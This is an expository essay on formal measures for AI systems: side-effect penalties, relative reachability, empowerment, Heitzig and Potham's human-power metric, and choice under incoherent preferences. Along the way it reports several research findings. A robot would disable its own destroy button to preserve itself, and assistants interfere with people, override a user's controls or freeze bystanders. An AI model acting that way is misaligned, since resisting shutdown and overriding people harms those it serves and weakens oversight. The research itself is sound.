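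For worlds with too many states to reach exactly, Krakovna and colleagues offer a version that gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance $\delta$ from the target gets $e^{-\delta}$ of full credit. If a refilled bucket is at distance 0.1 from the original, refilling it recovers about 90% of the loss. For the widow, the distance should be infinite and the credit zero. The designer has to supply a distance for every pair of states, just as they had to supply the yes-or-no equivalence rule it replaces.

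### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a similar measure from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. If the robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't later put flowers in that vase.

The robot therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete possible later tasks:

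$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V^*_i(s).$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the later task is $i$, and $V^*_i(s)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^n$ when the robot needs $n$ steps to complete task $i$ from $s$. The designer sets $\beta$, the weight on later tasks relative to the current one. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before then, since the current task might end at any step. In the paper, each later task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

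Reversibility is the special case in which the only possible later task is to return to the starting state. A designer who only asks "can it be undone?" gets the same result as one who assumes that people will later want everything back as it was and will be indifferent between all other outcomes. This equivalence explains why the test stops working once the original state is out of reach, because the only goal it protects can no longer be achieved. As with counting, the equivalence doesn't show that the designer had such people in mind.

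Rewarding the robot for later tasks can make it interfere with other people, as the starting-state baseline did when the robot blocked the pallet. If a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, the robot has a reason to take the dish away so that later tasks involving it remain possible. The simplest example from Krakovna and colleagues has just two states, which we can think of as the dish before and after someone eats it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gains by preventing the change unless tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the first.

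They define an incentive to interfere by removing the reward for the current task, so that the robot's only reason to act is to protect later tasks. The robot has an incentive to interfere if it could then earn more reward than it would by following the baseline behaviour, such as standing still.

Their solution is to filter out later tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The method adds an imaginary second robot that has followed the baseline behaviour from the beginning, and the first robot gets the reward for a later task only when both have completed it. If the first needs $n$ steps and the second needs $n'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. The second robot lets the customer eat the sushi, so it can never do a task that needs the sushi, and the first robot gets no reward for saving the dish.

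When actions have deterministic outcomes, this removes the incentive completely. Since $\max(n,n')$ is never less than $n'$, the robot can't earn more than it would by following the baseline. On each task it loses a reward of $\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, which equals $\max(\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^n,0)$, the quantity that relative reachability averages over states.

The proof doesn't extend to chance events. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of coming in and knocking over a vase. The robot should leave the visitor alone if they come and leave the vase alone if they don't, so it needs to compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular day. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna told AXRP that it was unclear how to do this in the real world.

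Krakovna and colleagues compared the method with a reward for reversibility in small gridworlds. The numbers are average interferences or side effects per episode, and the robots in the last two rows used exact calculations:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box pushed into a corner | Boxes stuck, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
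| Later tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later tasks, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversibility worked for the vase because the robot could walk around it and still return to the starting state. In the third world, every route to the goal moved the box so that the robot could not return to the starting state, so it took the shortest route and left the box in a corner. In the last world, the robot had to collect coins that disappeared when it picked them up, which made the task itself irreversible. Reversibility scored well on the sushi by an accident of the design, because the robot could never return to the starting state there and so had nothing to gain by interfering.

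The exact method ran out of memory in a version with three boxes. An approximate version using a neural network left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck, compared with 3 for a robot with no extra reward. That is a useful improvement, but these worlds were still very small.

Treating every later task as equally likely can also protect things that nobody wants. Blowing up a landmine permanently removes every state in which the mine is live, so the robot loses reward for it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The paper replaces the robot's own later tasks with a probability distribution over what others might value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of later tasks from human feedback. Both changes use information about people to make the list of goals more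 realistic.

### Choosing between two irreversible losses

Suppose a robot manages a nature reserve that has enough water for only one of its two ponds this summer. One pond holds the last population of a newt and the other the last population of a snail. Whichever pond the robot fills, the species in the other will die out.

The robot can't return to the original state either way, so the penalty for irreversibility is 1 for both choices. Waiting for more information, as the government did with its forest, doesn't help, because both ponds will dry out in the meantime.

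Relative reachability also gives a tie. There are four states: both species survive, only the newt survives, only the snail survives, or neither does. All four are possible at the start. If the robot saves the newt, only two remain possible, since the newt may still die out later. The penalty is therefore 1/2, the same as for saving the snail. Krakovna and colleagues work through the same calculation with two vases. A plan that loses both species has a penalty of 3/4, so relative reachability can reject needless loss, unlike the simpler test, but it gives no basis for choosing which species to save.

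These penalties compare each plan with the original state. If the baseline is instead what happens when the robot does nothing, it already includes the loss of both species. Saving the newt, saving the snail and letting both die then all have a penalty of zero, so the robot has no reason to fill either pond unless its task requires it.

Real policies often involve losses like these on both sides. Sunstein gives the example of cutting fossil fuel use to slow climate change. The cuts may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own, and nobody can recover the money spent on them. He also argues that the loss of a species is different in kind from other losses and that people don't value everything on a single scale. If he is right, even someone who knows exactly what will be lost may be unable to rank the two ponds.

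Buhr and colleagues quote the philosopher Holmes Rolston III's maxim against disturbing an ecosystem in a way that people can't reverse "if we later wish". Both choices violate it. Its wording also makes the value of reversibility depend on what people may later want, so someone who knew that people were more likely to want the newt back could use that to decide between them.

Splitting states can also break the tie, much as it changed the ranking of the warehouse yard. If the reserve records the newt population as large, small or gone, but the snail only as present or gone, the penalty is 1/2 for saving the newt and 2/3 for saving the snail. The robot would save the newt because the reserve records it in more detail.

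## Measuring the options of people rather than of the machine

Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what a robot could still do. A household robot with its own key could lock the front door without losing any options, even if Ruth, who lives there, has no key. To protect her options, the designer has to measure what she can bring about.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment turns this preference into a number that doesn't depend on any particular task.

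The calculation treats the world as a communication channel. Ruth's action $A$ is the message she sends, and the later state $S'$ is what arrives at the other end. Her empowerment in state $s$ is the channel's capacity,

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

$H$ is Shannon entropy, in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the later state is before we know her action, and the second measures how uncertain it is once we know it. The difference is the information her action carries about the later state. We take the largest difference over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over her actions. We use these distributions only for the calculation, and they don't describe how she behaves.

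Suppose Ruth has $k$ actions, each of which leads for certain to a different outcome. Once we know her action we know the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely, and then it equals $\log_2 k$. Two actions give her 1 bit, eight give her 3 bits, and a single action gives her none. Unreliable actions give her less empowerment. If she has two buttons, and each produces its labelled outcome 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits, and it falls to zero if each works only half the time.

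When actions are reliable, empowerment ranks menus by their number of distinct outcomes, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. It therefore also counts a dismal option as much as a good one, and it needs somebody to decide which outcomes are distinct.

For example, the robot might give Ruth either a key to the front door or a lamp. With the key she can stay at home or go to the park, the shop or her sister's, which is 2 bits. The lamp can show any of 16,777,216 colours, which is 24 bits. If the designer's list of states records only whether the lamp is on or off, the lamp gives her 1 bit and the key scores higher.

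*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) points out that empowerment is always at its maximum when every action leads to a different later state. As with reversibility, the designer has to limit how detailed the description of the world is. Otherwise every action leads to a different state, and a locked room gets the same score as an open one.

The designer also has to choose how far ahead to look. If the calculation covers three steps, a door four steps away adds nothing. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must make several such choices, which can change the result. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work differs in what it counts as the person's behaviour and in how it samples the future state.

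This objection has limits. Listing two ways of pressing the same button as separate actions doesn't change empowerment, because both lead to the same outcome. Like the average over random goals, empowerment ignores features of the world that actions can't affect, as *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) shows. The objection applies to things Ruth can control but doesn't care about, such as the exact shade of the lamp.

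### Helping people by raising their empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that a robot could help people without knowing their goals by raising their empowerment. They compared this with the more usual approach, in which the robot infers a person's goal from what the person does. In their gridworld, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square, and only the robot could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

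| Robot's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Raise empowerment | 100% (5.2 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infer the goal from all possible squares | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no more evidence about where they wanted to go. Raising the person's empowerment avoided this, but people took longer to reach their goals. Inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

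Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that could override their controls. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so they gave the copilot an extra reward based on how widely the lander's final position varied across ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the extra reward. When the experimenters gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can still reach many places.

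Hovering shows a general problem with maximising someone's options. Using one option usually means giving up others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family who can go on holiday to far fewer places after having a child. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might try to stop them from having one.

That paper measures *effective empowerment*, which uses how a person actually behaves instead of the most informative way they could behave. The robot therefore has to observe the person's actions, though it never infers a goal from them. The paper tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. In all three kitchens, its assistant outscored one that inferred rewards, by 72 to 60, 8.4 to 6.0 and 91 to 39.

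The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. If a person has rationality $\beta$, and $J$ is the reward they get on average over their possible goals, then over a long enough horizon

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

So raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's rewards are uniformly distributed over the list of states, so the guarantee depends on that list, just as Turner and colleagues' random goals do.

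Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. When the next lines are easy to predict, the programmer's typing carries little information, so the assistant should write them and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained it on the longest stretch of human-written code that a language model judged likely enough, given the code before it. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer, and they later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

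This is the most practical evidence for the approach so far, but it relies on a lot of information about people. The language model can predict the next lines because it has learned what programmers usually write. If most programmers would want the same ten lines next, the assistant writes them, which is close to guessing the programmer's goal when the goal is easy to guess.

### Bystanders

An assistant that raises one person's empowerment can lower someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in small gridworlds that contained a user, a bystander and movable boxes. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment over the episode than an assistant acting at random would have. There were 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

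| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and sometimes it left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants that inferred goals often used their ability to freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that they treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistants that raised empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to stop those movements.

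These figures count any loss, however small, and a random assistant is an odd baseline because it may free a trapped bystander by accident. Still, neither kind of assistant was designed to take the bystander into account.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. They weighted both people equally and noted that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave this choice to the designer, who can set a separate "caring coefficient" for each person or tell the robot to help whoever would be worst off.

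### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity doesn't clearly correspond to what anyone could achieve, and that it ignores people's mistakes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces it with a measure of how well people can attain goals. Their 2026 paper derives a revised version of this measure from axioms.

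The calculation starts with a set $\mathcal{G}$ of goals that Ruth might have, each of which is a set of states. Her capability to attain goal $g$ is 1 if the current state $s$ already belongs to $g$. Otherwise it is

$$C^g(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^g(s')\big],$$

the discounted average of her capability in the next state $s'$, or zero if nothing more can happen. This amounts to the probability that she attains the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. To work out the probability, the robot needs to know how Ruth would act if $g$ were her goal. It averages over the goals that other people might have.

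Her power is then

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}C^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ (zeta) is a number above 1 that makes unreliable goals count for less. If Ruth can choose among $k$ goals and attain any of them for certain, the sum is $k$ and her power is $\log_2 k$. More generally, her power is the logarithm of an effective number of attainable goals.

The main axioms are:

- *Coverage*: every state belongs to at least one possible goal.
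- *Neutrality*: power depends only on how attainable the goals are, and not on which goals they are.
- *Independence*: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that Ruth can't attain leaves her power the same.
- *Reliability preference*: making an already likely goal more attainable, and a less likely goal less attainable by the same amount, increases her power.
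- *Delay invariance*: reducing every capability by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
- *Additivity*: if two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power overall is the sum of her power in each.

These conditions, together with the requirement that power rises continuously with each capability, give the formula. Neutrality and independence make power depend on a sum with one term for each goal, and the rule about unreachable goals sets the term for any such goal to zero. Reliability preference and delay invariance then require each term to be the capability raised to an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from additivity. If Ruth can attain any of three goals at home and, independently, any of four by telephone, she can attain twelve combinations, and $\log_2 12=\log_2 3+\log_2 4$.

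The axioms for capability itself leave more freedom. Heitzig and Potham say openly that they chose the simplest formula that fits.

Neutrality has the same role here as anonymity in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. When every attainable goal is certain, the result is also the same, because power depends only on the number of attainable goals. The treatment of uncertainty is new. Suppose the robot can either repair the lift in Ruth's building or hire a driver. If it repairs the lift, she can always reach the park and the shop but never her sister's. The driver would take her to any of the three but turns up only 70% of the time. If we ignore delays and anything she can do at home, the lift gives a sum of 2. With $\zeta=2$, the driver gives $3\times0.7^2=1.47$, so the robot repairs the lift.

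But if Ruth is equally likely to want each of the three places, the driver gives her a 70% chance of getting where she wants and the lift gives her 67%. A robot that averaged over her possible goals, as Arrow did, would hire the driver. So the preference for reliability is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from ignorance about what Ruth wants. Heitzig and Potham make it because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

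Their main argument for setting $\zeta$ at exactly 2 is symmetry. If Ruth fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs, her power is $\log_2 k$. If she has no influence and all $k$ are equally likely, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta$ is 2. This symmetry has nothing to do with how much Ruth minds an unreliable driver.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

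$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi$ (xi) gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose that $\xi=1$ and that Ruth and a neighbour have 1 bit each, so $P$ is zero. If the robot takes away Ruth's last choice, her term in the sum rises to 1, and $P$ falls below zero however much power the neighbour gains. With a plain sum, as in Yang and colleagues' remedy, one extra bit for the neighbour would have made up for it.

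This comparison also depends on how the designer lists each person's goals. If the list splits each of Ruth's goals into two equally attainable versions, she gains one bit. At $\xi=1$ this halves her term in the sum, so the robot gives her less weight relative to the neighbour, although nothing in her life has changed.

### How many options to offer

A robot that maximises channel capacity would offer Ruth as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot also considers whether she would choose well among them.

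Suppose each dish on a menu would satisfy a different goal. In their model, Ruth picks the dish she wants from a menu of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1},$$

and every other dish is equally likely to be her mistake. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, the results are:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Effective number of goals |
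|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 71% | 2.02 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.13 |
| 12 | 40% | 1.94 |
| 20 | 28% | 1.57 |

The last column is the number of dishes multiplied by the square of the probability. It is largest when

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}=6.39,$$

so the best menu has six dishes. That menu is worth slightly more than two dishes that Ruth could choose between without error.

The answer depends heavily on both parameters. If $\beta$ is 3, the best menu has 19 dishes, and if it is 1, the best menu has two. With $\beta$ back at 2, lowering $\zeta$ to 1.5 raises the best number of dishes to 13, and as $\zeta$ approaches 1 the limit on menu size disappears. Psychologists could estimate $\beta$ by watching Ruth choose, but $\zeta$ is up to the designer.

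The robot also can't use the calculation to choose which six dishes to offer, because neutrality requires ignoring how much she would like them.

The same reasoning implies that if Ruth gives the wrong order 10% of the time and her discount is 0.99, the robot asks her to confirm once and then obeys. It eventually obeys because otherwise she couldn't attain the goal at all, so this measure avoids the problem of the hovering lander. But if the robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the other, because destroying it would permanently remove the help that gives Ruth much of her power. A designer who wanted people to be able to destroy the robot would have to protect that option separately.

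Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Every open square was a possible goal, so opening the door counted as an increase in attainable goals under almost any weighting. The experiment shows that the robot can learn to help someone without being told their goal, but it doesn't show how well the measure handles a choice between two doors.

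### How goal-agnostic the method is

Heitzig and Potham (2026) explore whether a "completely goal-agnostic" approach can make AI systems both safe and useful. They use the phrase to mean that the robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and their approach fits that description. But the robot still needs a set of possible goals, a weight for each one and a model of how a person would act on it.

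Coverage barely restricts the set of goals. A set containing only the goal "anything at all" satisfies it, because every state belongs to that goal. Ruth's power would then be zero bits whatever the robot did, and the robot would have no reason to help her. So the designer needs a more informative list, and Heitzig and Potham expect that language models could supply one. They point out that this would take only statistical data about human goals and no data about a particular person. The method would then rely on information about what people in general want, while remaining agnostic about what Ruth wants.

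The model of behaviour also includes assumptions about people's habits, their mistakes and the social norms they expect others to follow. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that this is realistic, but they include it because it gives the robot a reason to make promises. They also warn that training could produce errors in the robot's model that make its actions look more empowering than they are. If the model overestimates how well Ruth uses a complicated control panel, installing one will seem to empower her.

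Weighting goals equally brings back the problem of individuating options. Heitzig and Potham worry that the list may contain many more variations of some goals than of others, or that some goals may be much broader than others. Suppose the robot can put either the kettle or the front-door key within Ruth's reach, and her possible goals are drinking tea, going to the park and visiting her sister. The key makes two goals attainable and the kettle makes one, so the robot chooses the key. If the list instead has separate entries for five kinds of tea, the kettle makes five goals attainable, so the robot chooses the kettle.

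As an alternative, they suggest making every state a goal, so nobody has to write a separate list. This also simplifies the calculation, because the robot can work out a person's power in one state from their power in the states that follow. But the designer still has to decide what counts as a state, and splitting one state into several has the same effect here as it had with the warehouse yard. If the robot's description of the world distinguishes five kinds of tea, the kettle still scores highest. The 2025 paper had considered making single final states the goals and rejected the idea, partly because the resulting set wouldn't behave well when someone refined the description.

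Making every state a goal can also assign more power to someone who can't choose where she goes than to someone who can. Suppose Ruth is on a moving walkway that she can't stop or leave, and the robot's description divides it into eight positions. She will pass through all of them whatever she does, so the formula counts each position as a goal she can attain. With a discount of 0.99 and $\zeta=2$, her power at the start is 2.9 bits. If she could instead go to any one of three rooms and stay there, her power would be 2.0 bits.

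Channel capacity gives the more sensible answer of zero for the walkway, because Ruth's actions make no difference to where she ends up. The 2025 version avoids the problem by recommending a set of goals such that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one of them. Ruth can then be certain of attaining several different goals only if what happens depends on which one she has. But somebody has to sort the possible courses of events into goals, which brings back the separate list.

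### Letting the weights change

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground between their method and assistance games, in which the robot tries to learn what a person wants. The robot would start with no information about Ruth's goals and update a probability for each one as it watched her. These probabilities would replace the equal weights in the sum:

$$I_t(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}p_t(g)\,C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

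If the robot starts by giving each of Ruth's three goals a probability of 1/3, it chooses the key. After some weeks it might give tea a probability of 0.6, and the park and her sister 0.2 each. The kettle is then the better choice, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the robot became certain that she wanted tea, it would help her get tea and stop protecting anything else. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the robot learns and how fast it forgets. A robot that forgets moves its probabilities back towards equality, so it continues to protect goals that Ruth might take up later.

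Learned probabilities also reduce the problem with the five kinds of tea. If there is a 60% chance that Ruth wants tea, splitting tea into five entries splits the 60% among them, and the kettle still scores 0.6. But the method then depends more on people's actual goals, so it is open to Heitzig and Potham's own objection that those goals change and are hard to identify.

The initial weights still matter when the robot has little to learn from. If it starts with equal probabilities for seven entries, five of them kinds of tea, it initially gives a 5/7 probability that Ruth wants tea. Watching her in the kitchen will correct this if it is wrong. But if she has never had a key, her staying at home is no evidence that she doesn't want to go out. The robot's estimate of how much the front door matters would then depend largely on how the designer wrote the list.

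## When the person who will choose has no coherent preferences

Most measures of options, including indirect utility and effective freedom, assume that someone will later pick a best one, but some people have no best option. Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes, but in their model a mistake means failing to choose the one dish that Ruth wants, so they still assume that she has a best option.

### Cycles and gaps

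Suppose Ruth can spend Sunday at the allotment, the baths or the cinema. She prefers the allotment to the baths, the baths to the cinema, and the cinema to the allotment. Every pair has a best option, but the full menu of three has none, because for each place there is another she prefers.

A set of candidate orderings can't reproduce this cycle. Effective freedom is transitive because every candidate ordering is. If it ranks $\{a\}$ above $\{b\}$ and $\{b\}$ above $\{c\}$, it must also rank $\{a\}$ above $\{c\}$, but Ruth prefers $c$ to $a$.

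Three orderings can reproduce Ruth's choices by majority vote: $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$. Two of the three rank $a$ above $b$, two rank $b$ above $c$, and two rank $c$ above $a$. But effective freedom requires unanimity, and no pair has the same order in all three. It would treat Ruth as undecided about all three places, even though she has a definite preference between any two.

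Incomplete preferences are easier to handle. Suppose the person choosing between a poor democracy ($D$) and a secure country without political freedom ($S$) is also offered the same democracy with a small grant ($D^+$). This person prefers $D^+$ to $D$ but can't rank $S$ against either. The two orderings $D^+ \succ D \succ S$ and $S \succ D^+ \succ D$ are enough to represent these preferences, because both rank $D^+$ above $D$ but they disagree about how $S$ compares with each.

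The same method works for any transitive preferences with gaps over a finite list of options. We can fill each gap one way in one ordering and the other way in another, so that the orderings agree only where the person had a preference. Ruth has a preference between every pair of options, but her three preferences form a cycle, so no single ordering can contain them all.

Even with incomplete preferences, the orderings describe a menu's value well only if the person can use what is on it. Foster assumes that people learn which ordering is theirs before they choose, but someone torn between two countries may never learn this. A comment on the LessWrong essay *Why Not Subagents* describes how such a person can miss an improvement. Suppose the emigrant starts with $D$ and accepts a swap only when the new option is strictly better. The first offer is $S$, which can then be swapped for $D^+$.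 The emigrant turns down $S$ because it is not strictly better than $D$, and so never gets $D^+$, even though it was available from the start and both candidate orderings rank it above $D$.

### Scoring a menu by what the person would pick

We could instead replace "the best option" with whatever the person would pick. Economists describe this with a choice function, which assigns one pick to every menu. It is defined even for Ruth. But to score the menu, we still have to say how good her pick is.

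Suppose she picks the allotment when all three places are open. If the robot then closes the baths, only the allotment and the cinema remain, and she picks the cinema, which she prefers to the allotment. Judged by her own choices between pairs, she is better off with fewer options. Whichever place she picked from all three, closing one of the others would lead her to a place she likes better.

A robot that used this standard would never settle on a menu. After getting Ruth to the cinema, it could improve on that outcome by offering her only the baths, then only the allotment, and then only the cinema again.

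Temptation can also make a longer menu worse. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer score a menu $M$ by

$$V(M)=\max_{x\in M}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in M}v(y).$$

Here $u$ is how much the person values an option when calm, and $v$ is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest $u+v$. The last term subtracts the $v$ of the most tempting option on the menu.

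Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, retells an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein about a traveller at O'Hare Airport who sets off for a fruit and yoghurt stand and smells cinnamon buns across the walkway. Suppose yoghurt has a calm value of 5 and no temptation, and a bun has a calm value of 2:

| Menu | Pick | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt only | Yoghurt | 5 |
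| Yoghurt and a mildly tempting bun ($v=2$) | Yoghurt | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Yoghurt and a very tempting bun ($v=4$) | Bun | 6 − 4 = 2 |

In the second row, the bun makes the menu worse even though the traveller resists it. The formula is a simple case of Gorno's, with one taste added and one subtracted. It assigns every menu a number, so the traveller's preferences over menus are complete and transitive. This traveller wants fewer options, and a robot that knew the formula could choose another route through the airport.

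Context effects are harder to interpret. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever snack is at eye level, although few people care where a snack sits. Adding an option can also change what people choose. A customer might pick a cheap, bland snack over a tasty one at twice the price, then switch to the tasty one when the cafeteria adds a third snack at five times the price, because the tasty one's price now looks reasonable. The longer menu harmed the customer if the first pick was right and helped if the second was, but we can't tell which from the two picks alone.

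### A loss of options or a bad choice

In each of these examples, the longer menu still contains everything on the shorter one, so nobody has lost an option, though people may be choosing worse. A score based on what people pick reflects both the options they have and how well they choose, and separating the two requires a standard for judging the picks.

One common standard is what people would choose if they reasoned without bias, which economists call their latent preferences. Thoma argues that this standard faces a dilemma. If latent preferences are real mental states, every inconsistent choice goes against the person's better judgement, which is hard to believe of someone who picks a snack because it is at eye level. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who already knew everything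 might not want to read, but that would not justify closing a library to people who still have things to learn.

Even an ideal reasoner might lack a consistent ranking. A customer who wants snacks to be cheap, healthy and tasty may have no single correct way to trade these off, and could reasonably let the choice depend on how the shelf is laid out.

Thoma defends another standard, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that clearly rest on a mistake, such as when a vegetarian refuses a mince pie because they wrongly believe it contains meat. They then call one option unambiguously superior to another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever the cafeteria puts it, every other snack is unambiguously superior to it.

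This standard removes Ruth's cycle. Suppose again that she picks the allotment from the full menu. She never picks the baths when the allotment is available, or the cinema when the baths are available, so the standard ranks the allotment above the baths and the baths above the cinema. But she picks the cinema over the allotment when they are the only choices, and the allotment when the baths are open too. That comparison is ambiguous, so we can't tell by this standard whether closing the baths helped her.

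Bernheim and Rangel's standard also doesn't rank the bun against the yoghurt for a traveller who takes the bun when the smell is strong and the yoghurt otherwise, unless we have grounds to discard one of those choices. The traveller knows what a cinnamon bun is, so we can't discard the choice of the bun as a misunderstanding. We can therefore apply the standard without assuming coherent preferences, but it is least informative in the cases where an extra option seems to do harm.

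### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden tries to do without a standard for good choices. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he set out to defend consumer sovereignty (the idea that the economy should supply what people want) without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. Thoma explains that, for a single person, the criterion is set inclusion, so adding an option makes a menu better whatever the person then chooses.

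Applying the criterion to a whole economy takes more work, because one person can buy only what somebody else sells. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, gives each person a menu of possible trades and a choice function that need not be consistent in any way. The set of menus satisfies the criterion if it meets two conditions:

- The trades that people pick are possible in combination, so that every sale has a buyer.
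- If some other possible combination of trades is not on offer, at least one person in it already has a trade available that gives them the same goods and more money.

Suppose Ruth has a lamp, her neighbour has some cash, and the law forbids them to trade. Selling the lamp for £20 is possible but not on offer, and neither of them can get the same goods and more money in any other way. The ban therefore fails the criterion, and we can tell this without knowing whether either of them wants to trade.

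Now suppose that anyone can buy or sell a lamp at £20 and that sales match purchases at that price. A sale at £15 is still not on offer, and neither is one at £25, but Ruth could get £20 instead of £15, and the neighbour could pay £20 instead of £25. So the market satisfies the criterion.

Sugden proves that this holds for every competitive equilibrium, where everyone can trade freely at prices that balance supply and demand. A stronger version of the criterion applies the second condition to every group of people, including each person alone, so nobody has to trade. As the number of traders grows, only competitive equilibria satisfy this version. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the initial distribution was fair, so if Ruth starts with only a lamp, it requires only a market in lamps.

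The proof makes one assumption about what people want, that they always value more money. Sugden can't state this inside the model, which contains no preferences, but it is the reason for ignoring a missing sale at £15. Money suits this purpose unusually well because it can stand for everything else a person might buy. A household robot that offers keys, lifts and lamps has no equivalent that it can assume everyone wants more of.

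### Trading with inconsistent people

Someone with cyclic preferences seems easy to exploit with what philosophers call a money pump. If Ruth has a ticket for the allotment, a trader can charge her a penny to swap it for the cinema, another to swap that for the baths, and a third to swap back to the allotment. She ends up with her original ticket, three pennies poorer.

Foresight gives her some protection. If she works backwards from the last offer, she sees that accepting the baths will lead her to the allotment, which she likes less than the cinema. So she pays once, keeps the cinema ticket and stops. But *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that works even on someone who plans ahead, because the exploiter is persistent.

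Sugden's answer relies on competition between traders. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) models people whose preferences change over time, and Sugden works through a numerical example. Each person starts with one unit of wine and one of money, which stands for all other goods, to use over two periods. In the first period, people plan to spend a quarter of their budget on wine. In the second, they want to spend three quarters of their remaining budget on wine.

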